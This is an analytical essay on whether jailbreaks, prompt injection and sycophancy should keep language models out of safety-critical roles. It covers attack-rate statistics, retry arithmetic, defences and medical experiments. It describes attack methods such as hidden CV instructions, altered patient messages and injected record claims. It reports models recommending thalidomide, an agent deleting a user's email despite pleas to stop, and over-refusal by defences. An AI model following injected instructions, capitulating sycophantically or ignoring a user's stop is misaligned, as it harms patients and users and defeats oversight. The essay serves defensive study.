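# Conversational manipulation and the fitness of AI systems for safety-critical roles

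## The argument for disqualification and what it assumes

Large language models are programs trained on enormous collections of text to continue a passage one word fragment at a time. Companies have built them into chat assistants, web browsers, medical advice services and the cabins of driverless taxis. Developers train the models to follow rules, such as never recommending a dangerous dose, but people can often get the models to break those rules through conversation. *Conversational manipulation* means getting an AI system to depart from its intended behaviour through what someone says or shows to it, without altering its code or its weights (the numbers set by training). For example, a shopper might get a store's chatbot to promise a discount the store does not offer.

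Engineers, security researchers and public agencies disagree about whether this weakness should keep language models out of *safety-critical roles*, meaning tasks in which a wrong output can kill people, injure them or cut them off from an essential service. One example is setting the dose of a blood thinner. Some conclude that a system people can talk into misbehaving is disqualified because it will eventually hurt someone. Others answer that a manipulable model can be part of a safe system if its task is narrow and something other than the model checks its output.

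### The vocabulary of the dispute

A *jailbreak* is manipulation by the user that makes a model do what its rules forbid, as when a pupil gets an AI homework tutor to write an essay it should refuse to write. *Prompt injection* is input that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the input is in a document, web page, record or road sign that the model reads. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV. The recruiter's screening software follows it as an instruction and approves the applicant for interview. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a test of jailbreak resistance from the industry consortium MLCommons, counts jailbreaks as one kind of prompt injection,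 so figures under the two names may overlap.

A model can also go wrong without an attacker because of *sycophancy*, its tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. For example, a user might insist that a painkiller is safe to take with wine, and the assistant gives in when the user objects a second time.

Researchers who test deliberate manipulation report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get the model to do what the attacker wants. If twenty guests try to talk a hotel's chatbot into a free upgrade and five succeed, the rate is 25 per cent. An *adaptive attacker* studies a defence and changes the attack until it works.

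The remaining terms concern what surrounds the model. *Authority* is what a system may do without further approval, from giving advice to moving a machine. A bank's assistant that sends payments has more authority than one that only reads out balances. The *deploying organisation* puts the system into service and sets its limits. In this example, it is the bank, not the company that trained the model. An *external safeguard* is a check or limit outside the model that works even if the model behaves badly, such as a payment system that rejects every transfer above £200. *Functional safety* is the engineering discipline that keeps the risk from malfunctioning control systems below a stated level, for example by preventing a lift from moving while its doors are open. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.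 A railway might prepare one before running a new type of train on a particular line.

### Models, systems and software that does not converse

A language model takes text or images and returns text. The system built around it includes the software that supplies its input, the tools it can call, the permissions on those tools and the people who oversee it. The same model can write birthday poems in one system and handle prescriptions in another.

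*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts how two professions approach safety. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream"; for example, they assess a self-driving car on given roads at given speed limits. People who study the most advanced AI models mostly work "upstream", on what a model can do in general, such as whether it will produce instructions for a bomb. A jailbreak score is an upstream result, and we can't use it alone to answer a downstream question such as whether a patient will get the wrong drug.

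Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further, arguing that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a model makes sense only if it specifies the setting. They were writing mainly about misuse, though, and say the point applies less strongly to prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), sensibly argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use. That weaker claim is enough for the present dispute. How easily people can steer a model is one of several quantities that matter.

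Much of the automation in dangerous places does not converse. Waymo (2026), the driverless taxi company, has put Google's Gemini assistant in its cars for passengers to talk to. Passengers can ask Gemini to have the car pull over, but it does not otherwise control movement or routing, and separate software does the driving. Someone who manipulates Gemini might therefore cause an unwanted stop, but could not otherwise affect the driving. Industrial plants show a similar division. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, distinguish language models from predictive models trained on sensor data and from fixed control logic, and they place language models mostly in a plant's business offices. They also advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for the machinery. An argument from conversational manipulation therefore applies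 only to systems that take in language, including text on a sign or a screen, and not to all AI in transport or power stations.

### The premises

Written out, the argument for disqualification has five premises:

1. Someone can steer the model by what they say or show to it.
2. Someone will try.
3. The steered output reaches an action in the world.
4. The action harms people.
5. No available safeguard lowers that risk enough.

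If all five hold for a system, it should not have a safety-critical role.

The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, writing as aphyr in 2026, put it most bluntly: "you should not connect them to safety-critical systems, especially with untrusted input". In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Bruce Schneier (2025) supplies the fifth premise for agents, which are models equipped with tools to act on a user's behalf: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Others hold the view with conditions. David C advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, calls on Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport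 unless it has protection against manipulation and has passed tests in its context of use.

A related argument reaches much the same conclusion without assuming a manipulator. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, argues that generative AI should not be used where its failures could kill people, because it makes things up. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) points out that stopping a model from making things up would not protect it from manipulation, since a model can read its inputs accurately and still produce a corrupt result if the inputs are corrupt. A model that nobody could manipulate might also still make up a dose. Kingsbury combines the two arguments. He thinks that even trusted input is dangerous, and he cites a director of AI alignment at Meta whose agent deleted her email while she pleaded with it to stop.

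Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Goel and colleagues quote a draft international standard under which jailbreaks cannot be prevented entirely, and their own measurements are consistent with that. They gave 39 openly downloadable text models from 2025 a set of hazardous requests, first in ordinary form and then as jailbreaks. The share of acceptable answers fell from about 80 to about 60 per cent, and 35 of the 39 models dropped at least one grade. These percentages are rough, because the automated judge that marked the answers made many mistakes (in a trial it passed 17 per cent of the bad answers). The fall is better evidence than the levels, because the same judge marked both rounds.

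The second premise depends on who can reach the system and what they would gain by manipulating it. Some people will try to manipulate a public chatbot for fun. A tool that reads only a hospital's own sensor data may never be attacked, though sycophancy means that a worried or stubborn user can pressure it without intending an attack.

### The reply

Defenders of bounded use accept that people can steer the model but deny that this must end in an injury. Security researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and elsewhere make the general case in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They note that computer security has long dealt with untrusted components. Operating systems, for example, are designed on the assumption that any program might be hostile, so they control which files each program may open. The researchers would treat the model the same way.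 Separate software would check each action the model requests against a written policy and allow only what the policy permits. They hold that "a prohibited action blocked before execution is not a security violation", however badly the model behaved beforehand.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and some of the liars will succeed, so the employer caps refunds rather than looking for a worker nobody can fool. OpenAI applies this approach to its own products and acknowledges the need for it, reporting that one attack identified by outside researchers worked in half of the company's tests. After researchers manipulated the public chatbot of the company behind Utah's prescription renewal pilot, its co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied that "that text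 doesn't authorize a prescription", according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*.

The security researchers acknowledge some of the reply's limits. Their guarantee holds only if the policy is right and no action can bypass the check, and they say that verifying whether a policy captures what people meant is an open problem. Their approach also doesn't address sycophancy or invented facts inside the model. Nor does checking actions help when a chatbot's only output is advice. This gap matters for safety because a chatbot with little formal authority can still have considerable influence on a frightened parent, who may follow harmful advice that nothing has checked.

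Still, the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, since both would limit what the system can do. Kingsbury would allow language models to work under supervision so long as they cannot take actions that are unacceptable or impossible to undo. David C warns that some jobs may not suit a language model, and recommends fixed safeguards outside the model to constrain the system. They disagree about how many useful safety-critical jobs remain once the system's authority is that narrow, and whether fixed rules can detect harmful outputs. A rule that caps a dose is easy to write, but one that determines when a described chest pain needs an ambulance is much harder.

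### The chain as a product

The premises describe a chain, and a chain of this kind has an expected yield:

expected harms a year = encounters a year × share with an attempt × chance the attempt steers the model × chance the output passes the external checks × chance the act injures

Each factor applies only to the cases that survived the one before it. Take an invented system with a million encounters a year. One encounter in a thousand includes an attempt at manipulation, half the attempts steer the model, the external checks let through one bad output in a hundred, and one in ten of the resulting acts injures someone. These figures are illustrative and describe no real product:

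1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.5 harms a year

Without the external checks, the fourth factor is 1 and the result is 50 harms a year. The model is equally gullible with or without them. This is the reply in numerical form, and the reply needs evidence that the checks stop 99 bad outputs in 100.

That evidence is harder to get than it appears from the formula, because the factors influence one another. Suppose engineers measure the checks against ordinary wrong outputs and find that one in a hundred gets through. An adaptive attacker looks for wrong outputs that will pass the checks. If he raises the pass rate to one in five, the same system causes 10 harms a year.

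The chance of steering the model also depends on the task and the number of attempts. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, a newsletter article by manveerc, reports second-hand the results of tests that Anthropic, another AI developer, ran on its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model with safeguards on. When the model operated a computer, automated attacks succeeded 8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 50 per cent with unlimited attempts. They never succeeded when it wrote code. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, the rate would pass 50 per cent after nine attempts and keep rising towards 100. It stopped at 50, which suggests that repeated attempts work in some situations but not in others. Any estimate of the third factor therefore has to specify the task and how many attempts the attacker gets.

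The product also counts injuries without regard to their severity. An act that cuts off a city's water and one that causes a rash each count as one harm, so a system that could cut off a city's water needs a separate estimate for that act.

### What "eventually" adds

Kingsbury expects harm because models run so many times that even good safeguards get many chances to fail. The arithmetic is correct. If harms occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one within a given period is 1 − e^(−rate × years), where e is about 2.718. The improved system in the example, with one per cent of the original harm, causes 0.5 harms a year, so its chance of injuring somebody within ten years is 1 − e^(−5), or about 99 per cent.

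| Bad outputs that pass the checks | Expected harms a year | Chance of at least one harm in ten years | Chance of a first year without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no external checks) | 50 | practically 100% | practically nil |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 99% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 5% | 99.5% |

But the same arithmetic applies to any system with a rate above zero, because the chance of harm approaches certainty if one waits long enough. Even the system in the last row has a 50% chance of having hurt someone after about 140 years. "It will eventually hurt someone" is true of ladders, aspirin, and nearly every other widely used system, good or bad, so the rate of harm has to be what separates the acceptable ones from the rest.

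The word is still useful as a warning that a harmful system may cause no harm at first. The system that causes 0.5 harms a year has a 61 per cent chance of getting through its first year without any. Such a year rules out a rate of 50 harms a year but is very weak evidence against a rate of 0.5, yet the system's managers could easily read it as proof of safety. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) takes up the security researcher Johann Rehberger's worry that this is happening with prompt injection. Rehberger borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" for organisations that skip a precaution, get away with it and come to regard skipping it as normal. Investigators partly blame this pattern for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

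An injury rate is hard to judge without knowing how many systems are in use and what people would use instead. Half an injury a year across a million encounters is a rate of one in two million, but a hundred such systems would injure fifty people a year. Pavelle's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, points to patients who die because they cannot get their medication. If a manipulable system saves more of these patients than it injures, removing it would lead to more deaths. The comparison can also favour removal. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell plant operators to ask first whether an established technology already meets the need. Where an ordinary web form with fixed fields would work as well, a system that people can manipulate adds risk without any benefit.

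## Why language models can be steered by what they are told

A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's messages and any documents it consults as one stretch of text, which is why people can steer it by what they write. It has no equivalent of the separate fields in an ordinary web form, where the software treats whatever is in the date field as a date.

### One sequence of tokens

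Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in the whole sequence and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model runs once for each token in the reply.

Suppose a gas supplier runs a chatbot. Its engineers write rules, including one that anyone who smells gas should leave the house and ring the emergency line. When a customer types a question, the software finds a relevant web page and adds it to the input. The model gets the rules, the question and the web page as a single sequence, and all three affect each token of the reply.

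Developers put special marker tokens before the rules, the question and the web page, and the software can stop a customer from typing those markers. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, so their effect on the reply depends on how much weight the model has learned to give them. A sentence on the web page can have a stronger effect.

David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never runs the data as a command. He sees no equivalent for a language model, because it handles instructions and data alike, as text from which to predict the next token. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers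 mitigated SQL injection. This is an expert judgement about how the models work, and he doesn't claim to have proved it.

It is hard even to define which text an assistant should treat as instructions. People often want it to follow instructions in a document, such as a checklist in an email. Whether a given line of the email is a legitimate instruction depends on what the user meant, which isn't marked anywhere.

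### What training adds

A model trained only to predict the text of web pages may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on example requests with good replies, and then on people's judgements of which replies are better (*reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF). The finished model has a strong tendency to follow instructions in the text it is given and to produce replies that people like.

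A customer might use a jailbreak to get the gas supplier's chatbot to help reconnect a meter that an engineer has shut off. The rules forbid this, but the chatbot's training rewarded both helpfulness and following rules, and the customer's wording can lead it to help anyway. Prompt injection can happen even when the customer is honest. Someone else could put text addressed to AI assistants on a web page the chatbot reads, and the model may follow it because it has learned to follow instructions. Sycophancy is a risk when a customer smells gas but says it must be the drains. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so training can reward agreement, and the chatbot may reassure the customer when it should tell him to get out.

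A model that can recognise injected instructions may still follow them. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could often identify injected instructions when asked directly, yet still acted on them while using tools. A model makes separate predictions when it is asked whether a text is suspicious and when it is asked to carry out a task, and the first need not influence the second.

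### Pressure over several turns

At every turn of a conversation, the software typically sends the model the whole transcript, including the model's own earlier replies. If the model has already made concessions in those replies, another concession may be a more probable continuation than a sudden refusal. The user can also adjust each new message in light of the previous reply, which is not possible with a single request.

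Cisco, which sells network and security products, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time with single prompts and 24.7 per cent in conversations. The rate rose from 3.6 to 16.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18.1 to 73.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks on three Amazon models succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts. For Nova Micro, for example, the rate fell from 64.9 to 30.9 per cent.

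A single setting can matter as much as the choice of model. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 88.3 per cent of conversations, but in 43.5 per cent when the testers turned on its reasoning mode, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the researchers found no public benchmark or model documentation that showed such a difference. An organisation deploying a model therefore needs results for the configuration it will run. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they built their jailbreak test on a benchmark that focuses on single exchanges in English, so the fall they measured may understate what a persistent user could achieve.

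### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Training may not remove the weakness. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it leaves the model open to prompts that bring the behaviour back.

They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. They then treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

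P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything, and in a well-trained model it is tiny. A prompt changes the weights, much as each line of an anonymous letter changes a reader's guess about who wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the text comes from the bad part become:

odds after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

The main assumption is that the two parts remain distinguishable. When the prompt consists of text typical of the bad part, each further sentence must raise the logarithm of the last ratio by more than some fixed amount β on average. The odds then grow by a factor of roughly e^β per sentence, and growth of that kind eventually overcomes any α above zero. The authors also assume that the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Their first theorem states that a prompt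 then exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is as small a margin as one likes, and that this prompt needs no more than about

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

Experiments with Meta's Llama models suggest that log 1/α could lie between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With log 1/α at 20, the bad part has a weight of about one in 500 million. If β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. If more training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, log 1/α would rise by 6.9, and the attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences. The theorem would stop applying to the behaviour only if α were exactly zero.

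Training may help the attacker in one respect. The paper estimates that β was about five times as large in a model after RLHF as in a model without it. If that holds generally, RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also increases the effect of each bad sentence in a prompt. The paper leaves this as a conjecture.

They also prove a version for conversations. A refusal is text typical of the well-behaved part, so it shifts the odds back toward that part, and the attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt. This is compatible with Cisco's results, because the theorem bounds the amount of text that guarantees success, whereas Cisco counted how often actual attacks worked.

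The theorem's assumptions are open to dispute. A real model may have no part that stays bad whatever the prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest sentence after sentence, even though any model can be written as a mixture of two parts. The theorem also allows a prompt as long as the formula requires, and the paper notes that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model. The paper scores one sentence at a time, so a bad opening sentence counts as a failure even if the rest of the reply would be harmless.

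Even if every assumption holds, we can't tell from the theorem how hard an attack is in practice. The proof builds its prompt by sampling from the bad part of the model, which nobody can extract. The experiments used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 trained to behave badly, and about three sentences were enough to make the original do the same. They tested disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, which developers probably guard against less closely than instructions for a weapon. The formula doesn't account for the attacker's time, failed attempts or filters that block the prompt. Attacks may also be easier than the formula suggests, because its prompt lengths are upper bounds and shorter prompts may work. The theorem is a reason to doubt that training alone will ever make a model immune, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that a given attempt will succeed.

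### Defences inside the model

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's rules override the user's wishes and both override anything in a document. This training protects better against users than against documents. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small trade news site, states that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks on this ranking but 97.13 per cent of indirect injections. If those figures are right, roughly one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, against one direct attack in 10,000. The deploying organisation's rules also help. Anthropic reports that safety instructions at the start of the conversation improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests.

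Other defences mark the untrusted text more clearly or repeat the user's task after it. A developer can also add a classifier, which is a second, usually smaller model that checks the input for attacks or the output for harmful content. Ying and colleagues compared several of these methods on agents that did banking, travel and office tasks. The results below are for the attack that worked best on an undefended agent.

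| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 85.0% |
| Repeating the user's task after the document | 17.6% | 90.0% |
| Marking the document's text as data | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Classifier that screens the input | 3.6% | 40.0% |

The two defences that stopped nearly all the attacks also stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. With the classifier, it completed fewer than half as many as it did without one. The comparison is weakened because Ying and colleagues were promoting a rival method of their own, and because they used a fixed set of attacks rather than tailoring attacks to each defence. Classifiers that look for known phrases are especially easy to evade because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

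*Adversarial training* means attacking a model during its training and rewarding it when it resists. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack while other models learn to resist it. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios in one test, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train later models. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, and it did not refuse more legitimate requests.

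OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's own direct injections. That figure overstates the model's resistance, because the model had trained against the same attacker. On an outside benchmark of indirect injection, described below, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts 20 per cent of the time. Training on more attacks can also leave agents easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). The article warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

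Defences against sycophancy are harder to judge, because there is no attacker whose successes can be counted. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 5 states that sycophancy has "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. The same document reports that on some security-related coding tests the newer model refuses malicious requests much more reliably but also refuses more legitimate ones. Refusing legitimate requests also matters in a safety-critical role, because a gas supplier's chatbot that won't discuss leaks, for example, can't help someone who has one.

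### What attackers achieve

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore only a starting point, and results from people who keep trying new attacks are better evidence.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has worked with the leading developers to test their protections in this way. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they tested. But jailbreaks have become harder to find in some cases. The testers tried to get help with biological weapons from two systems released six months apart. They broke the first system's protections in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second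 system took an expert more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

Having to spend seven hours would deter most people who attack chatbots for fun, but not a determined group. Once a jailbreak is public, the next person may need only minutes, as with the first system. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red may also reduce the human effort, though OpenAI has not released GPT-Red.

The improvement is also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defences. It found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Companies have concentrated on weapons and have not given the same attention to bad advice about a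 gas leak or a drug dose. Anyone assessing a system for jobs that involve such advice should therefore not assume that breaking it would take hours.

The most detailed figures on prompt injection come from *system cards*, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark of indirect injection. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, 0.2 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had an interest in the ranking, although the security firm Gray Swan made the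 benchmark.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in its own software. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but it doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 2.3 per cent per scenario, a test of this size would still show no failures one time in 20. New tests also keep revealing weaknesses. In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, the security vendor PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though it has a commercial reason to find them.

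Developers' disclosures are difficult to compare. According to a VentureBeat survey, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave results for four kinds of task and for repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on known attacks, and Google had published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models. A hospital choosing between the three could not tell from these documents which was the hardest to manipulate.

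### The arithmetic of retries

In one of Anthropic's tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded 1 per cent of the time, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. The arithmetic shows why. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

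1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent and n is 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. It reaches 95 per cent after about 300 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, and the next table shows how far the formula's predictions are from measurements of Anthropic's models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and were measured while the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards.

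| Model | Success on first attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | practically 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula is roughly right for a few attempts but greatly overestimates the risk from many, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, as the Sonnet 4.6 results suggested earlier. An average first-attempt success rate of 1 per cent could mean that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success in every situation, in which case at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63 per cent of the time. It could also mean that attacks always succeed in one situation in 100 and never in the others. In that case, making 100 attempts in a randomly chosen situation succeeds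 1 per cent of the time, the same as making one.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because a tester assigns the situations, while a real attacker can search for one in which the model always fails. An attacker also learns from each failure, so the tenth attempt may be better than the first, in which case the formula is too optimistic. Cisco's conversations averaged about five prompts. Five independent attempts at the single-prompt rate would succeed 17 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, close to the 16.2 per cent that Cisco measured, and 13 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4, for which Cisco measured 24.7 per cent. Repetition alone could therefore account for the Claude result, but the build-up of the conversation seems to have helped the attacker against GPT-5.4. The comparison is rough because there were only about 100 conversations per model.

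The deploying organisation can also limit the number of attempts. At five a day, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 5 per cent chance on any one day. The limit delays a patient attacker but doesn't stop them, because they can still make 100 attempts in 20 days.

Banning accounts changes the sum more. Suppose the organisation detects each failed attempt with probability d and bans the account at once. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the ban is

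p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If p is 1 per cent and d is 10 per cent, this comes to about 9 per cent, however many attempts the attacker had planned. But someone who can open ten accounts is back at 62 per cent, so the effectiveness of a ban depends on how hard it is to open a new account. An organisation that checks its customers' identity can make this difficult, but a public website usually can't. Bans can also be dangerous in safety-critical work, because a gas supplier that locks people out after a few odd messages may lock out someone with a leak.

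Neither measure protects much against indirect injection. The attacker needs no account. He leaves text where other people's assistants will read it, and each reading is another attempt. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and early failures may expose him. That only works if he practises on the live system. GPT-Red practised in a simulation before it attacked a real vending machine that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, cutting one item's price to 50 cents, listing an expensive item at the same price and cancelling another customer's order.

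## Medicine: what experiments on manipulated models found

Several research groups have tested whether manipulation can make a language model give dangerous medical advice. In most of these experiments, an outsider tampers with the patient's message, someone puts a false statement into a medical record, or a company pays to promote its drug. The patient is rarely the manipulator. A safeguard against one kind of manipulation may not stop the others. For example, checking a patient's identity doesn't help if the false statement is already in the patient's file.

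### An outsider who alters the patient's message

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and chatbots. The South Korean team used 12 scenarios, including a pregnant woman with nausea and a person with toothache, and ran each one three times on each of three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each of the 108 attacked conversations had a matching control without an attack.

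In the attacked conversations, software altered the patient's request for treatment before it reached the model. Some alterations steered the model towards a treatment that might sound reasonable, such as red ginseng for diabetes. Others added invented studies or guidelines that favoured a dangerous drug. The attack succeeded if the model then recommended the unsafe treatment.

This happened in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4 per cent) and in 4 of the controls (3.7 per cent). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini failed in every attacked conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku failed in 30 of 36. Claude refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to the pregnant woman. Its other three refusals concerned an opioid for a cough or flu. The paper gives an attack success rate of 91.7 per cent (33 of 36 conversations) for the most harmful scenarios. But its table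 lists five such scenarios, or 45 conversations, so the paper seems to have swapped this figure with the 93.3 per cent for the level below.

When the simulated patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, 69.4 per cent of the attacked conversations still contained the bad recommendation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) puts the figure above 80 per cent for all three models, but the journal paper gives 38.9 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. A patient can therefore sometimes undo the attack by asking about safety, though this seldom worked with two of the three models.

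Lee, Jun and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the strongest models in October 2025. They used only the thalidomide scenario and ran it five times per model. This time the software added hidden instructions to the patient's first message, as a malicious browser extension could. GPT-5 and Gemini recommended thalidomide in all five runs and Claude in four. No model recommended it in the control runs. The attack was therefore possible against leading models, but five runs are too few to establish how often it would work. If the true success rate were 55 per cent, five successes out of five would still occur about one time in 20.

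It is also unclear how much of this danger is specific to language models. A browser extension that can rewrite the patient's message can probably also rewrite the reply the patient sees, and the paper mentions altered replies as a possible route. Even a model that nobody could manipulate would not protect the patient from such an extension, so the defence has to be in the browser.

### False statements in medical records

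Someone who can write in a medical record doesn't need access to the conversation to manipulate a model. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to HealthManagement.org's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, they put false medical claims to 20 models in more than 3.4 million prompts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, instead gives nine models and over a million prompts. The claims came from three collections. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each real hospital discharge note in the first, selected 140 health myths from online forums for the second, and validated the short invented cases in the third.

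The researchers asked each model to identify anything incorrect or fabricated, and counted a claim as accepted if the model didn't flag it. When the researchers presented the claims neutrally, the models accepted nearly a third of them. This was probably an easier test than ordinary use, because a hospital that asks for a summary of a discharge note doesn't normally warn the model that the note may be false.

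Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted 46.1 per cent of the false claims in discharge notes but 8.9 per cent of those in forum posts. The two sets of claims came from separate collections, so they differed in content as well as wording, although Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* describes them as the exact same claims in different language. A myth about garlic may be easier to recognise than a false instruction about what to drink after bleeding from the gullet.

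Another part of the study provides better evidence about wording. The researchers attached ten kinds of bad argument to the same claims. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when they added that many people believed a claim, but rose when they added that an experienced senior clinician confirmed it. Since the claim itself stayed the same, the models do seem to give some weight to medical authority, which an attacker can fake in a sentence.

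The models also differed widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6 per cent of the false claims, whereas some small models accepted over 60 per cent. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (weights) accepted more than 45 per cent on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25 per cent. MediPhi, a model trained for medicine, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer large models may do better. The results for small models may stay relevant for longer, because hospitals that want to keep records on their own computers may choose small models.

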